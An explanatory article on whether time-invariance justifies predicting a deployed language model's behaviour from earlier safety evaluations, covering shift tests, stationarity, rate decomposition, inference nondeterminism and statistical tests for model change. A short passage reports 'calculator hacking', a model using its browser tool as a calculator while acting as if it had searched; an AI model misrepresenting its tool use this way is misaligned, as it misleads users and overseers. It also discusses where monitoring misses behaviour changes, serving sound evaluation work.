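# Does time-invariance justify predicting a deployed AI model's behaviour from earlier evaluations?

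## What is time-invariance, and what does relying on an old evaluation assume?

A system is time-invariant if its response to an input does not depend on when the input arrives. The term comes from signal processing and control theory, where engineers apply it to filters, circuits and motors. People assume that an AI model is time-invariant when they test it once and rely on the result for months.

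Suppose a developer runs a safety evaluation on a language model in June. The evaluators send 1,000 test requests and judge 4 of the responses harmful, so the behaviour rate (the share of responses that show a given behaviour) is 0.4%, and the model passes. In December, a hospital considering the model copies the 0.4% from the developer's documentation into a risk assessment. This is ordinary practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of evaluation reports, and they will usually read a report well after the test. The hospital needs to know how the model will respond from December onward, but the 0.4% was measured in June. Evaluation reuse means using a result measured at one date to predict behaviour at a later date.

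A prediction from an old evaluation can lose its basis when the provider replaces the model. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested whether language models that accept audio can judge a child's age from speech. In May 2026, while they were still collecting data, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview, the endpoint they were using (an address at which one provider serves one model to outside programs), and replaced it with gpt-audio. On 30-second classroom recordings of 8- to 11-year-olds, GPT-4o Audio Preview had wrongly placed the speaker over 13 in 2.5% of its valid answers. On a different set of children's recordings, gpt-audio refused to answer the same question on all 924 attempts. The recordings explain part of this difference, because GPT-4o Audio Preview had also refused on 94% of attempts with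 the scripted clips from that set. But gpt-audio never gave an age for any clip, and Stewart and colleagues could not establish that the audio was reaching it. They conclude that a product whose age check had been validated on the retired endpoint could not rely on that result for the new one.

### The definition and the shift test

A signal is anything that varies over time. A system T turns an input signal x into an output signal y, written y = Tx. For a chatbot, the input is the stream of requests, each with its time of arrival, and the output is the stream of responses. T acts on the whole stream of requests, so a response can depend on earlier requests as well as the current one.

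The delay operator D moves a signal later by a fixed time τ and otherwise leaves it alone:

(Dx)(t) = x(t − τ)

The minus sign shifts the signal later, which can seem backwards at first. With τ = 2, the delayed signal at t = 3 has the value the original had at t = 1, so a pulse at t = 1 moves to t = 3.

A system T is time-invariant if

T(Dx) = D(Tx)

for every input x and every delay τ. On the left, one delays the input and then runs the system. On the right, one runs the system on the original input and then delays what comes out. DSPRelated's *Time-Invariant Filters*, an online textbook chapter, puts it in words: a time-invariant filter "performs the same operation at all times". Where outputs are random, as a language model's usually are, the output probabilities have to match rather than the outputs themselves. Both runs must also begin from the same initial state, meaning whatever the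 system has stored when an input arrives that can affect its response.

The shift test checks the definition directly. In the form that Wireless Pi's *Time-Invariant Systems* teaches to engineering students, it goes like this:

1. Delay the input by τ, feed it to the system and record the output.
2. Take the output that the system gave for the original input, and delay that output by τ.
3. Compare the two results. If they differ for any input or any delay, the system is not time-invariant.

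The system y(t) = x(t)², which squares its input, is time-invariant. Delaying the input by τ and then squaring it gives x(t − τ)², and so does squaring the input first and then delaying the result. This holds for every input x and delay τ.

The system y(t) = t·x(t), which multiplies the input by the current time, is not time-invariant. A unit pulse at t = 1 produces an output of 1. If the pulse is delayed by 2, so that it arrives at t = 3, the output is 3. A time-invariant system would instead produce the original output delayed by 2, which is still a pulse of height 1. In general, delaying the input by τ gives t·x(t − τ), while delaying the output by τ gives (t − τ)·x(t − τ). The difference, τ·x(t − τ), grows with the delay. Because the system drifts in this way, older test results predict its current output less accurately.

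The system y(t) = x(2t) is less obviously time-varying, because nothing in it grows or wears out. It plays the input back at double speed, so a pulse at t = 4 comes out at t = 2. If the input is delayed by 2, the pulse goes in at t = 6 and comes out at t = 3. In a time-invariant system, the output would also be delayed by 2, to t = 4. Here the delay is halved along with every other time. The rule never changes, but it is defined relative to a fixed zero on the clock, which is enough to make the system time-varying.

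Georgia Tech's *Lecture 4* (2020) points out that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is not time-invariant. Proving that a system is time-invariant means covering every input and delay, which algebra can do if the system's formula is known. If we can only observe the system, each run tests one input and one delay, so a pass does not show that time-invariance holds for the others.

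The definition requires the same behaviour at every delay, so a system can pass a test at some delays without being time-invariant. One of Georgia Tech's exercises is y(t) = (2 + cos t)·x(t), an amplifier whose strength varies between 1 and 3 and repeats every 2π units of time. It is not time-invariant, but someone who tested it only with delays of exactly 2π would get the same output each time, just shifted by the delay. Similarly, if a model's performance follows a daily or weekly cycle, an evaluator who repeats a test every Monday at nine could miss the variation. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) raises the possibility of such cycles as an objection to assuming time-invariance.

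In the hospital's case, τ is six months. Step 1 would be sending the June test requests again in December. Step 2 is copying the June figure into a December document, which delays the old output. The hospital has done only step 2 and is assuming that step 1 would have given the same figure.

### What time-invariance leaves open

A time-invariant system's output can still change from day to day if its input changes. A system that squares its input returns 1, 4 and 9 when given 1, 2 and 3 on successive days. Similarly, a chatbot that never changes will still give more harmful answers in a month when more people ask it for harmful things.

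Stationarity describes whether the requests themselves hold steady. A random signal is stationary if its statistics do not change over time. *Stationary Random Processes*, lecture notes from Stanford, gives the strict version, in which shifting any set of times by the same amount leaves the joint distribution of the signal's values at those times unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this, but a random walk, in which each step starts from where the last one ended, does not. In a stationary stream of user requests, each day's requests can differ from the last day's, but the input mix (the shares of different kinds of request that a system receives in a given period) must stay stable.

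Stationarity is a property of signals, and time-invariance is a property of systems. They are easy to confuse because both definitions involve shifting something in time, and the Stanford notes even describe stationarity as "time invariance of some, or all, of the statistics". Either can fail without the other. Time-invariance fails if the developer replaces the model while users keep asking the same things, and stationarity fails if users start asking different things while the model stays the same. A monitoring team that sees a rise in harmful answers can't tell from that alone which of these has happened.

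Even if time-invariance held perfectly, it would not by itself let one measurement characterise a system fully. IEEE's overview *Time invariant systems* explains that the property appeals to engineers because they can characterise a system fully from a single measurement, since the result "remains valid for all future moments". The hospital is relying on the result remaining valid, but full characterisation also requires linearity, which means that the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses. The overview adds that if a system is both linear and time-invariant, its response to one very short pulse determines its response to every other input.

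Without linearity, the response to a pulse does not determine the response to other inputs. The squaring system turns a pulse of height 1 into a pulse of height 1, as do a system that cubes its input and one that leaves it unchanged. The measurement stays valid forever, but it cannot be used to distinguish the three systems. Language models are not linear in any useful sense, since the response to two requests pasted together is not the two separate responses pasted together. So time-invariance would justify the hospital in expecting the same behaviour in December on the requests tested in June, but it gives no information about requests the evaluators never sent.

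### What an evaluation measures, and on what

Even in June, the model's true rate of harmful answers to requests like those in the test may not have been 0.4%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and their uncertainty is calculated differently. Four harmful answers in 1,000 is an exact count for the responses tested, but as an estimate for similar requests it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%.

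An evaluation's prompts may also differ from what users send. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), developers generally build safety evaluations from prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for finding rare failures, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, even on the day of the test.

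The result also depends on how the evaluators ran the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI bodies), tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the sampling settings (which control how random the responses are) and whether safeguards were on. It includes the provider because different companies may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities", for instance because one of them stores the weights at lower numerical precision.

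The T in the definition should stand for the whole deployed system, not just the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because users send their requests to the whole system. It includes everything that turns a request into a response: model weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling settings, serving software, filters, tools and stored memory. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, add routing, which decides which model handles a request, and the search components that fetch documents for the model to read. They also note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on the two services.

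Whether a system passes the shift test can depend on where one draws its boundary. In March and April 2026 users complained for weeks about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. The cause was three changes to the product, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) the model weights were not affected. One of the changes was an instruction in the system prompt to be less wordy, which Anthropic added on April 16 and withdrew on April 20 because, in combination with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality. The system therefore passes the test over that period if it is defined as the weights alone, but fails if it is defined as the whole product.

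Stewart and colleagues had a problem with an even smaller component, the software library that packaged their recordings for Google's Gemini. An old version encoded the audio twice, so the model received an unreadable string but still gave an answer. For one recording of a 7-year-old, it estimated an age of 48 with the old version and 7 with the new one. The library ran on the researchers' own machines, so a provider would be unlikely to count it as part of its model, but it is part of the system for a company selling an age check.

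We can always make a system that fails the test for time-invariance pass it by redrawing the system's boundary, so claims that "the model" has not changed deserve some suspicion. If we count the factor t in the earlier example, y(t) = t·x(t), as a second input instead of part of the system, the system just multiplies its two inputs. Delaying both inputs delays the output by the same amount, so the system is now time-invariant. But predicting its output is no easier, because we have to know what the second input will be in December. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) redraws the boundary in the same way when it defines "model" narrowly and treats the system prompt as merely an input to the weights. That definition is reasonable, but it means that "the weights are time-invariant" can be true and still be of little use to a hospital whose patients' requests all pass through a system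 prompt that may change.

The effect of a change outside the weights seems to vary from model to model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an experiment that held the weights fixed and varied only the scaffolding, the software that structures the conversation. One scaffold raised a Claude model's score on one measure of interaction to the top of the scale but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. So we cannot assume that a change outside the weights is harmless, or that it is serious.

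### Evaluation reuse as an inference

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to set the hospital's reasoning out. Reynolds describes each empirical claim by five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. Where a field differs between the evidence and the claim, someone owes an argument for crossing the gap. The period counts like the rest, and an unchanged product name is no argument. For the hospital to conclude that about 0.4% of responses will be harmful in December, it needs all of the following:

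1. The system that the evaluators tested in June was the deployed system that users were reaching in June.
2. The test requests resembled the requests that the hospital's own users send, in kind and in proportion.
3. The stream of requests is stationary, so that the input mix in December is what it was in June.
4. The deployed system is time-invariant over those six months, and starts from an equivalent initial state.
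5. What the evaluators scored as harmful is what the hospital means by harmful.

Time-invariance is only premise 4. If a hospital writes its own system prompt, premise 1 fails. If its patients also ask different things from what the evaluators asked, premise 2 fails too, even if the patients' requests stay the same from month to month and the developer never changes the model. The 0.4% could still be right when a premise fails. For example, an update might change the wording of every response without changing the rate of harm. But the hospital would no longer have its original reason to expect the same rate, and would need other evidence.

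The premises need different kinds of evidence, and the people who rely on them cannot always get it. The hospital can examine its own requests and decide what it means by harm, but it cannot inspect the developer's servers. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that seven published quantitative safety results. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one the evaluators had tested.

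## What do time-invariance and stationary inputs together allow one to infer?

If a deployed system is time-invariant and the stream of requests to it is stationary, the chance of a harmful response is the same in December as in June. *Entropy and Information Theory* (Gray, 1990) proves a general version of this for communication channels, and the proof also applies to a chatbot.

### Time-invariance for random outputs

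In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input sequence into a random output sequence, such as a noisy telephone line. Gray describes a channel by the probability of each output event F given each input sequence x. For a chatbot, x is the stream of requests, and F could be "the third response is harmful". DF is the same event moved τ steps later, so if τ is 10, DF is "the thirteenth response is harmful".

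A channel is stationary if

P(DF | Dx) = P(F | x)

for every input sequence x, event F and delay τ. Suppose the third response to some stream of requests has a 4% chance of being harmful. If we delay the whole stream by ten steps, the thirteenth response must then have a 4% chance of being harmful.

Gray shows that this condition reduces to the earlier definition, T(Dx) = D(Tx), for a channel with no randomness. So a "stationary channel", despite its name, is a time-invariant system with random outputs.

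Gray counts time in steps and warns that the input and output shifts must cover the same amount of physical time. If a channel puts out three symbols for each one it takes in, shifting both sequences by one symbol misaligns them. A language model's responses vary in length, so it is simplest to count each whole response as one output.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

By Gray's Lemma 9.3.1, if a stationary source (a random input signal) is connected to a stationary channel, the inputs and outputs together form a stationary process. To prove this, let E be any event about requests and responses together, such as "the fifth request is about medication and its response is harmful". For a given request stream x, let E(x) be the set of response streams that would make E happen.

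1. The probability of E is the average of P(E(x) | x) over all the request streams x that users might send.
2. Now delay the event by ten steps, so that DE concerns the fifteenth request. Write each request stream as Dx′, where x′ is the same stream moved ten steps earlier. The response streams that make DE happen are the ones in E(x′), each delayed by ten steps.
3. Because the system is time-invariant, those delayed responses to Dx′ have the same probability as the original responses to x′, which is P(E(x′) | x′).
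4. The probability of DE is therefore the average of P(E(x′) | x′) over the streams x′. Because the requests are stationary, x′ has the same distribution as x, so this average equals the one in step 1.

Time-invariance is needed only for step 3 and stationary requests only for step 4, and neither premise can replace the other.

Real requests are not strictly stationary, since people ask different things at night and at weekends. Gray extends the lemma to sources whose probabilities settle down when averaged over longer and longer periods. If such a source feeds a time-invariant system, the averaged probabilities of the responses settle down too. A regular weekly cycle is not a problem if we compare whole weeks. But the averages may not have settled by June. If the hospital introduces its chatbot one ward at a time through the autumn, the requests in June and December could still be quite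 different.

### When a long average gives the true rate

The lemma is about probabilities, which evaluators have to estimate from counts. To do so, they need the average over a long run to approach the expected value. The Birkhoff–Khinchin theorem guarantees this for a process that is both stationary and ergodic. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compressing stationary ergodic sources* defines a process as ergodic if every event that a shift in time leaves unchanged has probability 0 or 1.

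The same notes give a simple example of a process that is stationary but not ergodic. It draws a random value once and repeats it forever. Its statistics are the same at all times, but its long-run average is whatever value it drew.

A provider could create this situation by accident. Suppose it tosses a coin to assign each new account permanently to one of two configurations, with harm rates of 0.2% and 0.6%. For an account chosen at random, the chance of a harmful response is 0.4% on every date. But the evaluators' own account will average either 0.2% or 0.6%, however many requests they send, and the hospital's account may be on the other configuration. The evaluators would need to test more accounts. Gray quotes the general result that any stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. A long average estimates the rate for whichever of them is in effect.

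Ergodicity does not require successive values to be independent. MIT's notes include a process that alternates between 0 and 1, with a coin toss deciding which comes first. It is ergodic, and its average is one half either way. However, Gray points out that two ergodic processes can form a non-ergodic pair. Suppose that medication questions alternate with routine ones, and that the provider alternates requests between two servers. Then either every medication question goes to the first server or every one goes to the second. If the servers behave differently, the long-run harm rate depends on which server happens to get the medication questions.

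### Inputs that nobody has tried

Time-invariance alone supports predictions only for inputs that someone has already tried. Strictly, each such input is a whole stream of requests, sent in the same order from the same initial state. The predictions can extend a little further if the system is what Gray calls a memoryless channel, in which each response depends only on its own request. Then a June result for one request applies to the same request at any later time, whatever comes before it.

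Engineers can infer much more when a system is also linear. Suppose that a linear, time-invariant filter turns a pulse of height 1 into an output of 1, followed by 0.5 one step later. We want its response to a new input, 2 followed by 3. This input is a pulse of height 2 plus a delayed pulse of height 3:

- The pulse of height 2 produces 2, then 1.
- The pulse of height 3 produces 3, then 1.5, starting one step later.
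- Adding the outputs at each step gives 2, 4 and 1.5.

Time-invariance lets us delay the known response, and linearity lets us scale and add it. If h is the response to a unit pulse, the output for any input x is y(n) = Σ x(k)·h(n − k), summed over k. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals and Systems* sets problems in which students work out responses to new inputs from the response to one known input.

The squaring system shows how this fails without linearity. *Signal Processing First* (McClellan, Schafer and Yoder, 2003) expands the square of a sum and finds a cross term, 2αβ·x₁(t)·x₂(t), that neither input produces alone. Inputs of 2 and 3 give outputs of 4 and 9, which add up to 13, but an input of 5 gives 25. The missing 12 is the cross term, and testing 2 and 3 separately would not reveal it. Similarly, good answers about each of two medicines don't show that a model will give a good answer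 when a patient asks about taking them together.

A nonlinear system might do almost anything with an untested input. *Analysis of Nonlinear Filters*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a system with memory that replaces all music by Beethoven with something by Mozart. A chatbot could answer all 1,000 of the evaluators' requests safely and every other request harmfully, and still be time-invariant, as long as it responded to the same requests in the same way later.

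Evaluators avoid this problem by sampling. If the test requests are a random sample of what users send, the average result on the sample estimates the average result on all users' requests, including those nobody tested, without requiring superposition. But sampling gives only an average, and that average depends on the mix of requests.

### Splitting a change into two parts

If each response depends only on its own request, the behaviour rate is R = Σ q·b, summed over request types, where q is the share of requests of a given type and b is the probability that a response to that type shows the behaviour.

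Use the subscript 0 for June and 1 for December. The change in the rate is

R₁ − R₀ = Σ q₁b₁ − Σ q₀b₀

Now subtract and add Σ q₁b₀, which is the rate that the June system would have shown on December's requests. This gives

R₁ − R₀ = Σ q₁(b₁ − b₀) + Σ (q₁ − q₀)b₀

The first sum, the system term, measures the effect of changed behaviour on the same types of request. The second, the mix term, measures the effect of users asking for different things. Time-invariance makes the system term zero and stationary requests make the mix term zero, so if both hold, R₁ = R₀.

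Demographers have long used the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) links the machine-learning version to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which researchers use to explain disparities between groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms for a predictive model, calling them outcome shift and covariate shift.

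For an invented example, suppose that in June 90% of the requests to a hospital's chatbot are routine questions and 10% are about medication. The system gives harmful answers to 0.5% of the routine questions and 4% of the medication questions. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%. Here are four ways that December could differ, with the two terms in percentage points:

| Month | Mix (routine/medication) | Harm rates (routine/medication) | Overall rate | System term | Mix term |
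|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 90/10 | 0.5% / 4% | 0.85% | – | – |
| December, system worse on medication | 90/10 | 0.5% / 8% | 1.25% | +0.40 | 0 |
| December, more medication questions | 60/40 | 0.5% / 4% | 1.90% | 0 | +1.05 |
| December, both of these | 60/40 | 0.5% / 8% | 3.50% | +1.60 | +1.05 |
| December, offsetting changes | 30/70 | 0.5% / 1% | 0.85% | −2.10 | +2.10 |

When only the mix of questions changes, the overall harm rate more than doubles, even though the system is time-invariant. Doubling the harm rate on medication questions raises the overall rate by less, because few users ask those questions.

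When both the system and the mix change, the split between them depends on which we change first. The formula above changes the mix first, which assigns 1.60 points to the system and 1.05 to the mix. If we changed the system first, it would get only 0.40 points and the mix would get 2.25. The total is 2.65 either way. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) has the same problem when it divides the gap between benchmark and deployment performance among several assumptions, and it treats the result as a rough ranking. That seems right here too. The split shows whether either kind of change matters, but "60% of the increase came from the system" would be more precise than the method allows.

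A nonzero system term also doesn't prove that the system changed. The probability b is an average over all requests of one type, so if patients start asking about more dangerous medicines, b for medication questions rises even though the system is the same. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer test requests in each. The standard of judgement can also change. If doctors lower the recommended dose of a drug in September, an answer that was fine in June becomes harmful in December.

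The mix term can in turn hide an effect of the system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that users' inputs may depend on the model's earlier responses. If an update makes answers about medication less clear, patients will send more follow-up questions about medication, and the formula will count these as a change in the mix. Gray's lemma has the same limitation, because it takes the distribution of inputs as given, regardless of the outputs. We could treat only the opening message of each conversation as input, but then the user becomes part of the system and has to be time-invariant too.

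### A real forecast split in this way

OpenAI's researchers made a similar split in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast GPT-5.4's rate after release. After the release, they repeated this with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Comparing the two simulations isolates the effect of the change in conversations, and comparing the second with the real deployment isolates that of the test environment, such as tools that worked differently.

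Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The model was the same throughout, and most of the largest errors came from the wrong environment rather than the wrong conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also found that the two sources of error could act in opposite directions and partly cancel, like the offsetting changes in the table.

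The simulations regenerated only one reply per conversation, so they could not capture how users would react to a new model. Simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, which suggests that the model's responses had only a modest effect on users' later requests in ordinary chat. This effect could matter more in long tasks.

### What a steady rate proves

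The last row of the table has the same overall rate as June, 0.85%, although neither premise holds. The system has become much safer on medication questions, and users ask seven times as many of them. A hospital that monitored only the overall rate would see no change. If its patients later returned to the June mix of questions, the rate would fall to 0.55%, and the hospital couldn't tell why from that rate alone.

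A small change in overall performance can also hide a large change for one group. Singh and colleagues imagine an algorithm that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the drop for some group of patients could be large enough to harm them.

Hospitals can do better by tracking the input mix and the rate for each type of request. Suppose they track everything and find that requests and responses together form a stationary process. Then the requests are stationary, as Gray shows, but the system need not be time-invariant. Its behaviour could change over time on a set of inputs that has probability zero without affecting the joint process. In the formula, a type of request with q = 0 contributes nothing to R, even if its b changes.

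This is a serious limitation for safety because an update could change how a model responds to a request that no patient has yet made, and even perfect monitoring of the hospital's traffic would not reveal the change. With finite data, monitoring can also miss changes in responses to very rare requests. Production monitoring can therefore support reusing earlier evaluations for the requests that current users send, but not for requests from a new group of users or an attacker.

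### The premises that evaluation reuse needs

The hospital's inference requires the same system, the same initial state, the same inputs and an agreed meaning of harm. It also requires a test large enough, and varied enough in accounts and conditions, for its average to be close to the true rate. Testers often take these premises for granted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists eight assumptions behind existing test methods that may not hold for AI agents. One is that test evidence remains valid until a declared change to the system triggers a new validation. This combines the same-system premise with the assumption that someone will announce every change. Another is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, which is part of what makes a sample large enough.

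The inference needs a separate premise about the system's initial state, because a time-invariant system can respond differently to the same request depending on what it has stored. Gray lists channels with arbitrary starting states among the cases that stationary models describe poorly.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent deployment, and good results must extend beyond the prompts tested. The list has no separate condition for the passage of time, so anyone reusing an old result has to add one.

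Kaur calculates how large a sample has to be. If the true harm rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 trials. If the rate is 0.1%, reaching the same threshold takes about 3,000 trials. Telling two low rates apart is harder still. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77, so it should barely change anyone's view of which rate is correct.

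Reliably detecting very rare behaviours takes a very large sample. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calculates which new kinds of misbehaviour an audit of about 700,000 sampled responses could be expected to find. It assumes that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate the audit could reliably detect was 0.00286%, or about 20 cases in the sample.

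A bigger sample reduces only the sampling error, not the system term or the mix term, which arise after the test. If the hospital's mix moves from 90/10 in June to 60/40 in December, a million test requests in June would give a very precise estimate of 0.85%, but the rate in December would still be 1.9%.

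## How can the shift test be run on a deployed language model?

To run the shift test on its chatbot, the hospital would send the June test requests again in December and compare the two sets of responses. A mismatch alone doesn't show that the system has changed, because a language model often gives different responses to the same request a minute apart.

### Why identical requests get different responses

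A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ, or logit, for every token i in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all tokens j

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software then draws a token with these probabilities. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, and at T = 0 the software just picks that token.

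Responses to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

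This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor changes the order of additions depending on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

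Fixing the random seed makes the random draws repeatable but, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, does not remove these numerical differences. Providers can remove the effect of batch size by forcing the same order of additions for every batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

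Whether the system is random depends on where we draw its boundary. The server's calculation gives the same result every time for exactly the same batch, so the server could pass an exact shift test at temperature 0 if we count all users' requests as the input. But evaluators control only their own requests, so for them other users' traffic is a source of randomness inside the system. If traffic is heavier at midday than at night, the response probabilities could also depend on the hour, even if nobody has changed the model.

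The numerical noise is usually tiny. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on several models and four types of processor, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, although the noise in the logits was similar everywhere. This follows from the formula above, because at T = 1 a small change δ in one logit changes that token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

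Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often the noise changes the top token by running a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at each of these the two highest logits had been within 0.05 of each other. They found almost the same amount of noise in batches of 2 and 64, whereas Fu and colleagues found more noise in larger batches.

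Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found no noise with texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, although with texts of 384 tokens it affected more than half of the steps in batches of 8 and 16. An evaluator who used only the longer texts could wrongly conclude that exact comparison works.

### Comparing two samples

Time-invariance for random outputs requires only that the probabilities match, so the evaluator needs to compare distributions. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The test assumes that nothing has changed and computes a statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the samples differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if nothing has changed. The evaluator rejects the assumption if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. At that level,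 the test will reject about 5% of the time even when the system is the same. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects when there has been a change of a given size.

A permutation test finds the p-value by shuffling the dates among the measurements. Suppose an evaluator measures the logarithm of some token's probability three times in June, getting −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, and three times in December, getting −1.5, −1.6 and −1.7. The averages differ by 0.5. If the date made no difference, every way of dividing these six numbers into two groups of three would be equally likely. Only 2 of the 20 ways give averages that differ by at least 0.5, so the p-value is 10%. With three measurements per date, the p-value can't be lower than this, so the test can't reject the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level, however large the change. With four, there are 70 divisions and the p-value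 can fall to 2.9%.

The shuffling is valid only if the measurements would be interchangeable in an unchanged system. If an evaluator takes all the June measurements at night and all the December ones at midday, a difference in server load could cause the test to reject even if the model hasn't changed. Spreading the measurements over the day in both months avoids this.

### Repeating the benchmark

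The most direct method is to repeat the June evaluation and compare the rates of harmful responses. The hospital needs only ordinary access to the chatbot, the test requests and the June count. The test also measures the behaviour the hospital cares about, but it has little statistical power when harmful responses are rare.

Suppose an evaluator sends 400 prompts in June and 400 in December, and the true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%. We expect 8 failures in June and 16 in December, a difference of 8. If the rate had instead been 3% on both dates, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 400 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 4.8. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects the hypothesis of no change only if the counts differ by more than 1.96 × 4.8 ≈ 9.5. The observed difference will exceed this threshold only about 38% of the time, so the evaluator will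 usually miss this doubling.

Raising the power to 80% would take about 1,140 prompts per date. A change is harder to detect in the hospital's case because its rate of harmful responses is lower. If that rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, repeating the 1,000 June requests would detect the change only about 20% of the time, and 80% power would take about 5,900 requests per date. These figures hold if the two sets of responses are independent. If the model tends to fail on the same prompts each time, comparing the results prompt by prompt gives more power.

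When a test finds no failures in n trials, Kaur's sample-size arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Zero failures in 3,000 trials bounds the rate at about 0.1%. The bound applies to the date of the test and is little help in detecting change. If the rate rose fifty-fold between two test dates, from 0.001% to 0.05%, an evaluator could easily see zero failures in 3,000 trials on both dates.

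Repeating tests often is also expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing samples of text

A benchmark score ignores most of what is in a response. A model could change every answer it gives and keep the same score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, using a measure of distance between distributions called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To compare two dates, their test works as follows:

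1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
2. On each date, collect an average of ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.
3. Score the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Add the average similarity within the June sample to the average within the December sample, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two samples. This is the estimate of MMD.
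5. Find the p-value by shuffling the dates and recomputing the estimate many times.

Suppose a chatbot's two June responses are "take with food" and "take with water", and its two December responses are "take after food" and "take after meals". If each word is one token, the similarity is 2 within June and 2 within December. The four pairs of one June and one December response score 2, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.25. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. If the distribution had not changed, the estimate would average zero over repeated samples.

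The test needs only text, but someone must have kept the June responses. Gao and colleagues tried it on models altered by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, or by watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test's median power was 77.4% at the 5% level, though it was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) with more than 50% power after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. An audit of a commercial endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than $1.

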